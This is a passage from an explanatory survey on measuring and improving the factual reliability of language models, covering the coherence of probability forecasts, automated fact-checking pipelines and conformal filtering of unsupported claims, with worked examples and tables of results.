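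The program chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if not. The arbitrage profit is

max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)],

where the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. In words, the program looks for the bets whose worst result is as good as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The result is zero if the probabilities are coherent.

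In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller intervals for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the full interval for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, the bettor receives a third on one smaller interval and owes a third on the full interval. If z lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 either way.

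The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. To make them coherent, at least one answer must change by at least the amount of the profit, and none has to change by more. Here, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes them add up. These profits are on a different scale from those of Paleka and colleagues because the prices here are fixed and the total stake is limited. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.05 on this measure and 0.01 on theirs.

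The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of this. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent at 0.1994, roughly a hundred times as much. The models' accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Even so, the coherence and accuracy rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. A coherence test can therefore separate models on a sample too small to show which forecasts better.

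### What makes forecasts less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar ran their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. When they added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would rise, the average profit increased by 0.0024. Adding questions can never reduce the profit, because the bettor can ignore them, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. The more closely linked sets still had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

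Irrelevant notes from the user had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%". Such a guess will cause incoherence if it pulls every answer towards 70%. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation might both move from 0.50 to 0.55 and add up to 1.10.

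Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but giving it a suggested forecasting procedure or a news headline about the company made them less coherent.

Unlike adding notes, asking about an event and its negation together lowered the profit, though pairing less closely related events raised it. When the model answered all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. This fits with *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), in which most models scored very well on consistency among the possible outcomes of a single event. Models seem able to make a set of probabilities fit together when they see the whole set, but users who ask in separate conversations don't get that benefit.

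Averaging up to five repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The averaged set can't be more exploitable than the individual sets are on average, but it can still be incoherent. Most of this model's incoherence is therefore stable, and repeating the same question would not reveal it.

### Repairing incoherent forecasts

In Paleka and colleagues' method, the calculation that finds an arbitrage profit also produces a coherent set of probabilities. In the example above, it replaces 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.449 and 0.551. They used this calculation to repair forecasts by GPT-4o mini. For each question, the program wrote linked questions, collected the model's answers and adjusted the original forecast. It could then repeat the process using the repaired forecasts.

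Applying a repair once does not guarantee consistency, even on the rule the repair uses. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to a question and two successive paraphrases. Combining neighbouring answers gives roughly 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which still disagree. The table shows the average arbitrage profit on several checks, and the Brier score, after four rounds of each repair on the news questions.

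| Measure | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Expected-evidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts for negation removed most negation violations but doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those for paraphrases and conditional probabilities did not.

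The expected-evidence repair did better, with a lower average profit on all ten checks. But across the repairs they tried, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks the repair didn't target. They tested only a few repairs on one small model, so a repair that used all ten rules together might work better.

Another option is projection, which finds the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains that projection always lowers the total Brier score over the linked questions, whatever happens. It can still make an individual forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both to 0.45.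 If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error drops from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was correct, is now off by 0.05.

This result also means that some of the correlation between coherence and accuracy is automatic, because incoherence itself raises the Brier score. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.20, which adds at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, to its average Brier score over 14 questions. The Brier scores in that study differed by only 0.019 at most.

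Yuan and colleagues tried to use the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which number to change. GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave a probability and its reasoning for each question and for a set of linked questions. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the whole set and revise each forecast. The training rewarded accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original numbers. These are the results on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test:

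| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of implication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | not compared here |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |

The reasoning seems important, since most of the gain in accuracy disappeared without it. But simply averaging ten runs achieved about 70% of the gain. The model was also trained and tested on the same three types of rule (negation, implication, and sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 1), so the results don't show whether the repair carries over to conditional probabilities.

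Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its probabilities more consistent, though not on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training Qwen3-8B on forecasting outcomes reduced the arbitrage profit available from its forecasts on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall. The profit fell by 75% on the "and" check, but consistency on the negation check got worse.

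### Coherent but wrong

As with yes-or-no answers, many false forecasts can pass a consistency check. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. It gives each event a probability of 1 if the event would happen in that imagined future and 0 if it would not, and these probabilities satisfy all the rules of coherence. A bettor would almost certainly win money from this forecaster, but the win is not guaranteed because the prediction is logically possible.

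A model's probabilities can fit together even if it gives every accident a probability of zero, and an accuracy score may barely penalise the model for this. If an accident happens in 1% of cases, always answering 0% gives a Brier score of 0.0100, and always answering 1% gives 0.0099. It could take thousands of cases to tell the two forecasts apart by their scores, but only the 1% forecast would give anyone a reason to take precautions.

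Training for coherence can produce forecasters like this. Dragonevskiy penalised the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B for the profit a bettor could make from its answers, while also training it to answer factual questions. Violations of negation almost disappeared, but in two of the four training runs the answers became uninformative. The model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Eight of ten runs avoided this when the training also penalised inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, before any such training, had almost no incoherence on the study's main measure, but this is poor evidence of good judgement because the model was also close to certain on nearly every question, even though some were about invented things.

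Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report that common methods for reducing calibration error left violations of logical structure unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

### From stock returns to harms

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence about other subjects. But incoherence is not limited to stocks. In Yuan and colleagues' test, which included questions on politics, sports and economics, the sum of GPT-5.1's original probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 (an average squared error of 0.047).

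Forecasts about the distant future are also incoherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the average for next-day returns. The longer instructions may have caused some of this increase. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks.

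The effect of irrelevant notes may well carry over to questions about harm, because people who ask about a danger often mention their feelings. One of the notes that made the stock forecasts less coherent came from a user who was "honestly pretty scared". The ranking of models and the size of the profits are less likely to carry over. The researchers did not test whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes, and their experiments with notes and grouping used only one model.

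Stock returns are also unusually easy to check because each range has exact limits, which makes the links between events certain, and the model receives 60 past returns. Questions about harm often use terms without exact limits, such as "safe" and "dangerous", though careful definitions can help. Yuan and colleagues had one model write the linked questions and another filter them, and a manual review of 150 of the approved sets found no errors. But many warnings about harm contain no probability, so these checks can't be applied until the model provides one.

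A forecast of harm can also change the outcome. If a model predicts that a dam will probably fail, engineers may reinforce it, and the probability of failure then depends on whether they have seen the forecast. Fluri and colleagues note that their method does not cover this case, because it treats the model's answers as separate predictions that do not affect the future.

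## Checking claims against outside evidence

Automated fact-checking compares a model's claims with documents instead of with each other, so it can catch errors the model makes consistently. But the documents have to cover the claim, and the program that compares them, usually another language model, has to read them correctly.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and a model replies: "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. You can request one by dialling 119, and the hospital may charge for treatment." (The example is adapted from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026).) A typical fact-checker works in five steps:

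1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the reply into three claims, about the fee, the number to dial and the hospital's charges.
2. **Restore missing context.** "You can request one by dialling 119" means little alone, so the model rewrites it as "People in Japan can request an ambulance by dialling 119."
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The program turns each claim into a search query and collects passages.
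4. **Judge support.** A model compares each claim with its passages. A Japanese source states that ambulance users pay nothing, which refutes the first claim. Other passages support the remaining two.
5. **Compute the score.** Evidence supports two of the three claims, so the score is 2/3, or 67%.

The score looks respectable, although the one wrong claim is the answer to the question.

### FActScore and SAFE

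In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) defined a model's score as the share of its claims that a reference source supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

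Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It estimated the overall score with an error of under 2%. Its individual verdicts could be wrong more often than that, because accepting five false claims and rejecting five true ones leaves the score unchanged.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The ambulance example violates the second assumption. Wikipedia sometimes violates the third. Min and colleagues found an article that credited a film-maker with one debut award in a table and several in the text.

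The score also ignores how much a model leaves out. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), which introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), accounts for omissions with a measure called F1@K. K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. If evidence supports S of an answer's n claims, precision is S/n and recall is S/K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set to 8, an answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.375, and scores 0.55. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.89.

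SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A model writes a query for each claim, reads the results and refines the query, so it can search again when the first search finds nothing useful.

### How extraction can change the result

The extraction step can change a score even when the answer stays the same. If the extractor added "Japan has ambulances" to the three claims above, evidence would support three of four, and the score would rise from 67% to 75%.

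Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set out three requirements for extracted claims:

- **Faithful:** if the original text is true, the claim must be true.
- **Complete:** the claims cover everything in the text that someone could check, and leave out what nobody can. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", an extractor should take the two numbers and drop "iconic".
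- **Understandable alone:** the claim keeps any context that affects the verdict. If John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, "John Smith supports government regulations" is too broad, because a search might find him opposing regulations on healthcare.

To test the last requirement, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. They did not require claims to be atomic because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting them. For example, splitting "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually produce the claim "California exists".

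Their own extractor, Claimify, first removes content that nobody can check. It then resolves ambiguous wording, dropping any sentence whose meaning the context doesn't settle, and finally splits the rest into claims. The table compares Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, with all four using GPT-4o. For SAFE, the table includes only the extraction step.

| Extractor | Claims tested for faithfulness | Faithful | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information left out | Adequate context |
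|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims were faithful but missed 44% of the checkable information, so a fact-checker would miss any errors there. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, so the checker would be judging statements the model never made. Claimify had the best balance, but its advantage on context was only about two percentage points. Some of the remaining context failures may come from the search, since the two versions of a claim can bring up different pages.

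Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring. Their own judgements of faithfulness matched GPT-4o's for 75 of 80 sampled claims.

### When sources conflict

A judge that sees one passage supporting a claim and another contradicting it has to choose between them. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces this judgement with a calculation. It builds a graph in which every claim and every passage is either true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage starts with a high one, such as 0.99, which the user can lower for less reliable sources. A language model then estimates whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and how probable that relation is.

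Suppose the claim is that a museum opened in 1998. One page supports it with probability 0.8. Another states that the building was a factory throughout 1998, which contradicts the claim with probability 0.9. If we treat both pages as certainly true, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Allowing each page a 1% chance of being wrong raises the probability to 0.32, so the claim is classed as contradicted. Now suppose a third page states that the factory moved out in 1997. It doesn't mention the museum, but it casts doubt on the second page. In Marinescu and colleagues' example with this structure, the probability rises to 0.59, and the claim is classed as supported.

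A claim with a probability of about 0.5 is undecided. Usually this means that the search found nothing relevant, but two equally strong sources on opposite sides also give 0.5, and a user would want to know which happened. The method can also count the same evidence twice. If another website paraphrases the first page, the claim's probability rises from 0.32 to about 0.64, even though the second page adds no new information about the museum.

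On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, FactReasoner identified supported claims with an F1 of 0.83 using Llama 3.1 70B. The best methods that judged each claim separately scored 0.73 with the same model. The gain came from comparing every claim with all the passages found for the whole biography. A version that compared each claim only with its own three passages scored 0.71. A version that used all the passages but left out the links between them still scored 0.83, so resolving conflicts between passages does not explain the gain. Marinescu and colleagues did not give the rival methods this larger pool of passages, so a simpler method might have improved as much with it. On four other datasets without human labels, FactReasoner's results were similar to those of its rivals.

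Pooling evidence also requires many more comparisons. A biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim needs up to 31 × 93, or 2,883, comparisons, whereas a claim-by-claim judge needs 31. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the method to claims about risk.

### How well current checkers find errors

Factual errors in medical answers are hard to catch by checking against retrieved evidence. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on answers whose factual errors clinicians had marked. The model judged each claim using ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million. With the best of four search methods, it refuted only 25.6% of the errors, and 56.4% of the claims it refuted were actually wrong. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" verdicts as detections too raised the share of errors caught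 to 55.8% but lowered precision to 47.1%. On SciFact, where experts wrote the claims from research papers, the same system refuted 81.4% of the false ones.

The evidence seems to be a bigger problem than the judge's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the process and found GPT-5.4's reasoning sound in 89% of cases, but rated only 14.5% of the passages as good on all five of its criteria. These included covering the right patients and directly supporting or contradicting the claim. Even a relevant passage may be hard to apply. For example, a claim may give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams while the passage gives it per kilogram of body weight.

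Switching to Google Search lowered the share of errors caught to 17.4%, and more reasoning didn't raise it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the limitation is fundamental, but their tests don't fully support this, because the judge had a fixed set of passages and couldn't search again.

Fact-checkers can also miss errors in a question that the answer leaves uncorrected. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) puts a false premise into 400 questions on health, finance and law. In one, the false premise is that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, and the question is who performed the first heart transplant. A model can correctly name the surgeon and the year without mentioning that kidney transplants came first. A fact-checker would give this reply a perfect score because every claim in it is true.

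Qwen3-30B failed to correct the false premise in about 22% of cases, counting invalid replies. But a SAFE-style checker with web search found almost the same number of correct facts per answer with false premises (7.70) as without them (7.65). On basic law questions, F1@8 was higher with false premises (82.7%) than without them (68.7%), probably because the answers were longer. The researchers needed a separate judge, GPT-5-mini, to detect uncorrected premises. It agreed with people on 90% to 95% of sampled replies.

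Niwa and colleagues tested how well six models judge claims taken from chatbot answers. The answers responded to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The table shows the average F1 over the three labels for four of the models.

| Judge | No evidence | Deciding passage | Up to ten pages | Pages plus the full answer |
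|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.707 | 0.691 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.618 | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.521 | 0.353 |

The commercial models were only slightly better than the smaller open ones when the researchers supplied the deciding passage, but much better when the models had to find it among several pages. The open models did much worse when they were also given the chatbot's full answer. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when it was given the deciding passage, and 93% when it was also given the question and the answer. It seems to have used the chatbot's answer as evidence that the answer was correct.

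All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side claims, although the difference was statistically reliable for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of direct answers and 77% of side claims when it had the relevant page.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Researchers disagree about whether to improve the search for evidence or the judging of claims against it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), replacing retrieved passages with ones human annotators had chosen raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. Poor evidence could be worse than none, since adding retrieved passages made Llama models less accurate on social-media claims about the climate.

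By contrast, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that when evidence was easy to find, the model's main problem was judging it correctly. They gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, 293 claims to check against small collections that contained little except the relevant evidence. Of its 62 errors on claims with evidence, 56 occurred when it had the complete evidence. When they switched to all of Wikipedia or large web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model plan further searches did not recover the loss. Whether finding evidence or judging it is the main source of error therefore depends on how hard the evidence is to find.

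The model also reached a verdict too often when it had more text. Annotators had labelled 65 Wikipedia claims as lacking enough evidence, and the model gave the same label to 49 of them with the small collections but to only 14 with the full one. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, since the full Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

The judge can also be inconsistent. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests again, with random sampling switched off, 20 verdicts changed. In another case, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict was "supported". A program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

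Larger models made this mistake too. In a comparison of ten judges, eight sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages. In 19 of these 27 cases, the reading pointed to the right answer. Comparing a judge's verdict with its reasoning is therefore a useful way to check the judge.

### What outside evidence adds to internal checks

Outside evidence can correct an error even when two models share it. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-8B named Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, Qwen3-14B, which is from the same model family, accepted the answer as well documented. It rejected the answer after web search results named Johnny Depp instead.

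However, a verdict is only as reliable as its source. Niwa and colleagues limited their evidence to 1,397 web domains, mainly of governments, companies, universities and news organisations. This excludes anonymous blogs, but Huang and colleagues found false statements even on authoritative medical sites. Sources also go out of date, and nearly half of the questions in the Japanese study have answers that can change, so a verdict needs a date. Annotators in that study could not settle 29% of the claims, although they had about nine candidate pages for each. A system that deletes every unsupported claim would therefore probably delete some true ones.

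Checking claims one at a time can also miss a contradiction within an answer. Suppose a model writes that a company was founded in 1998 and, two paragraphs later, that it was founded in 1999. One page gives the year the company was registered and another the year it began trading. If the search finds a different page for each claim, both pass, and the answer scores 100%. FactReasoner is more likely to detect a problem because it compares both claims with both pages, but its graph has no direct links between claims. An entailment model could compare the claims with each other, as ConCoRD does with answers to separate questions. For a biography with 31 claims, that would add 465 pairs to check.

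## Deleting factual claims that fail a check

The simplest way to handle claims that look doubtful after a check is to delete them, but this needs a cut-off, and any cut-off will probably delete some true claims and keep some false ones. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that leaves errors in at most a chosen share of answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from conformal prediction, an older statistical method that can attach an error rate to any predictor's output.

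### Choosing the threshold

A program first splits each answer into claims and scores each claim higher the better supported it seems. Almost any check can produce the score, which could be, for example, the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. People or a judging model then label the claims in n example answers as supported or unsupported.

For each labelled answer i, the program records Vᵢ, the highest score among the answer's unsupported claims, or −∞ if it has none. Keeping only claims that score above a threshold t removes every unsupported claim from the answer exactly when t is at least Vᵢ.

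Take nine labelled answers with these values, in ascending order:

−∞, −∞, 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.90.

The value for a new answer is unknown. If the new question resembles the labelled ones, this value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when ranked with the labelled values. In eight of those places, it is no higher than 0.68, the eighth labelled value. So if the program keeps only claims that score above 0.68, there is an 8/10 probability that no unsupported claim remains, which meets a target of 80%. If the new answer's claims score 0.95, 0.74 and 0.50, the program keeps the first two and deletes the third, even if the third is true.

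For a general target of 1 − α, the threshold is the kth-smallest value, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If no two values tie, the chance that a new answer keeps no unsupported claim is k/(n + 1). This is never below the target and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). With nine labelled answers and a target of 95%, k is 10. There is no tenth value, so the program has to delete everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers.

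Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples contained it. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from about 25% to about 80% and deleted roughly half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and deleted only about 10% of the claims.

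A self-consistent error gets the highest possible score, because it appears in every sample. If more than about a fifth of the labelled answers contain such an error, a target of 80% raises the threshold to the top of the scale. Unless a second score breaks the ties, the program then deletes every claim, and the guarantee holds only because the answers are empty.

### What the guarantee does not promise

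The proof assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Its guarantee for a threshold chosen on biographies therefore does not apply to questions about drugs.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all questions. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, used one threshold for eight topics with a target of 80%. For Gemma 3 12B, 87.7% of answers about movies met the standard, but only 65.1% of answers about artworks did. The researchers then trained a small network to predict from each question how strict the threshold should be, which narrowed the range across topics to between 77.7% and 81.4%. Both versions deleted about 81% of the correct claims.

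The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled answers. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small. Still, somebody who labels 25 answers once and aims for 80% could easily end up nearer 70%.

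"Supported" means only that the labeller accepted the claim. If a judging model shares an error with the model that wrote the answer, it may label the false claim as supported, and the filter will then keep it. Mistakes in splitting the answer into claims also carry over into the filtering.

The target applies to whole answers, so 80% means that four answers in five should contain no unsupported claim, not that 80% of the claims should be supported. The guarantee does not cover whether the remaining text answers the question. In the example about ambulances in Japan, the filter could correctly delete the false claim about the fee and leave only the number to dial. The method also treats all deletions as equally harmless, although deleting a warning can do far more harm than deleting a birthplace.

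Deletion can also break an argument. If a filter removes "x = 4" from a solution and keeps "so 2x = 8", the reader can't see where the second step came from. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Empty answers

An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported because it contains nothing unsupported. A filter can therefore reach a high target by deleting nearly every claim. To detect this, researchers also report non-empty coverage, the share of answers that still contain at least one claim.

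Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three sets. The models could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The researchers scored each claim by multiplying a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then taking the highest product over all passages. Each model also labelled its own claims. These are GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column is the product of the second and fourth.

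| Target | Non-empty coverage | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that are fully supported | Questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 62% |
| 85% | 63.0% | 46.6% | 82.2% | 52% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% | 43% |
| 92.5% | 35.8% | 23.7% | 86.2% | 31% |
| 95% | 17.23% | 10.7% | 89.14% | 15% |

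At the 95% target, the share of all answers that count as fully supported is

(1 − 0.1723) + 0.1723 × 0.8914 = 0.828 + 0.154 ≈ 0.98.

The filter meets its target, since about 98 answers in 100 contain no unsupported claim, but about 83 of those 98 are empty. The other 15 or so are fully supported, compared with 65 in 100 without the filter. The filter cuts answers with an unsupported claim from 35 in 100 to about 2.

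On the other two question sets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, 36.5% and 51.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers still had content after deletion at the 95% target, and about 95% of those answers were fully supported. Llama 3.1 8B kept slightly more non-empty answers on all three sets.

The scoring method may be one reason so many true claims are deleted. Similar texts can contradict each other, so a similarity score can rank a false claim on the right topic above a true claim whose evidence matches it less closely.

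A month earlier, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Rehman and Yeh tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini with a fixed search procedure in which the model rewrote its query after each search. At the 95% target, non-empty coverage ranged from 9.7% to 51.4%. The lowest figure was for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, where 71.7% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

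The 71.7% figure is too high because it averages the rates from 100 ways of splitting the questions, giving a split with one non-empty answer as much weight as a split with ten. Overall, 96.43% of answers, including empty ones, counted as fully supported, and the other 3.57% kept an unsupported claim. Only 9.70% of answers were non-empty, so 37% of those contained an unsupported claim. Without filtering, 24% to 44% of answers contained one, depending on the model and question set. For this combination, the answers left after filtering may have been no more reliable than unfiltered ones.

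All these figures come from small samples. Each split used 30 labelled answers to choose the threshold and 30 to test it. At a 95% target, k is therefore 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim alone sets the threshold. Because the splits reused the same 60 answers, the highest-scoring unsupported claim among all 60 was in the labelled half about half of the time. The same claim therefore set the threshold in about half of the splits for each model and question set. If the judging model labelled that claim wrongly, meeting the target could require deleting far fewer claims.

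A different kind of guarantee covers a set of answers instead of a single one. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) sample several answers to a question and filter out the doubtful ones, so that at least one acceptable answer remains with a chosen probability. They cap the chance of sampling no acceptable answer at α and the chance of filtering out all the acceptable ones at β, so the total failure rate is at most α + β − αβ, or 9.75% if both are 5%. If the maximum number of samples can't meet the chosen α, the system declines to answer. The user still has to work out which of the remaining answers is right.

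### Usefulness and robustness

Non-empty coverage counts an answer with one trivial claim as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter measure called sufficient correctness, the share of answers with enough correct information for a reader to work out the right answer. A second version counts only questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient. For example, if 80 of 100 unfiltered answers are sufficient and 20 remain so after filtering, the first measure is 20% and the second is 25%. The second isolates the damage done by the filter, because a filter can't add information that the model left out.

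The researchers also tested what happens when new answers differ from the labelled ones. They chose thresholds using claims that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study, then filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully supported answers often fell below the target, with the largest drop on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change, but they deleted many more true claims and didn't do so consistently with other models.

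In another test, GPT-5 nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer as plausible false ones. Reliability fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. The drop doesn't contradict the proof, since the new answers no longer resembled the labelled ones. The test was also demanding, because the researchers kept only false claims that GPT-5 nano judged it could have written itself.

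Adding false claims to the labelled answers helped only if enough were added. When 25% of the claims in the new answers were false, but only 10% in the labelled ones, reliability stayed far below the target. Matching the proportions brought reliability back up but left many more answers empty. To match them, an operator would also need to know in advance what proportion of false claims to expect.

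On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or outperformed much larger language models that rated each claim. Larger raters were not reliably better than smaller ones. Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers about as well as Qwen3-32B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. At high targets, though, every scorer deleted a large share of the true claims.

Chen and colleagues report a more than 100-fold saving in computation compared with gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger raters. Their own estimates for processing the same amount of text, 4.9 × 10¹¹ and 1.44 × 10¹³ operations, differ by a factor of only 29. The saving would exceed 100-fold if gpt-oss-20b rated every claim five times, as the raters did in some of the tests.

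These scorers also had an easy task, because the researchers gave them a document containing the necessary information. The smaller models in Niwa and colleagues' study did much worse without such a document, so a small entailment model may be a good choice only after another program has found the right evidence.

### Making a claim less specific

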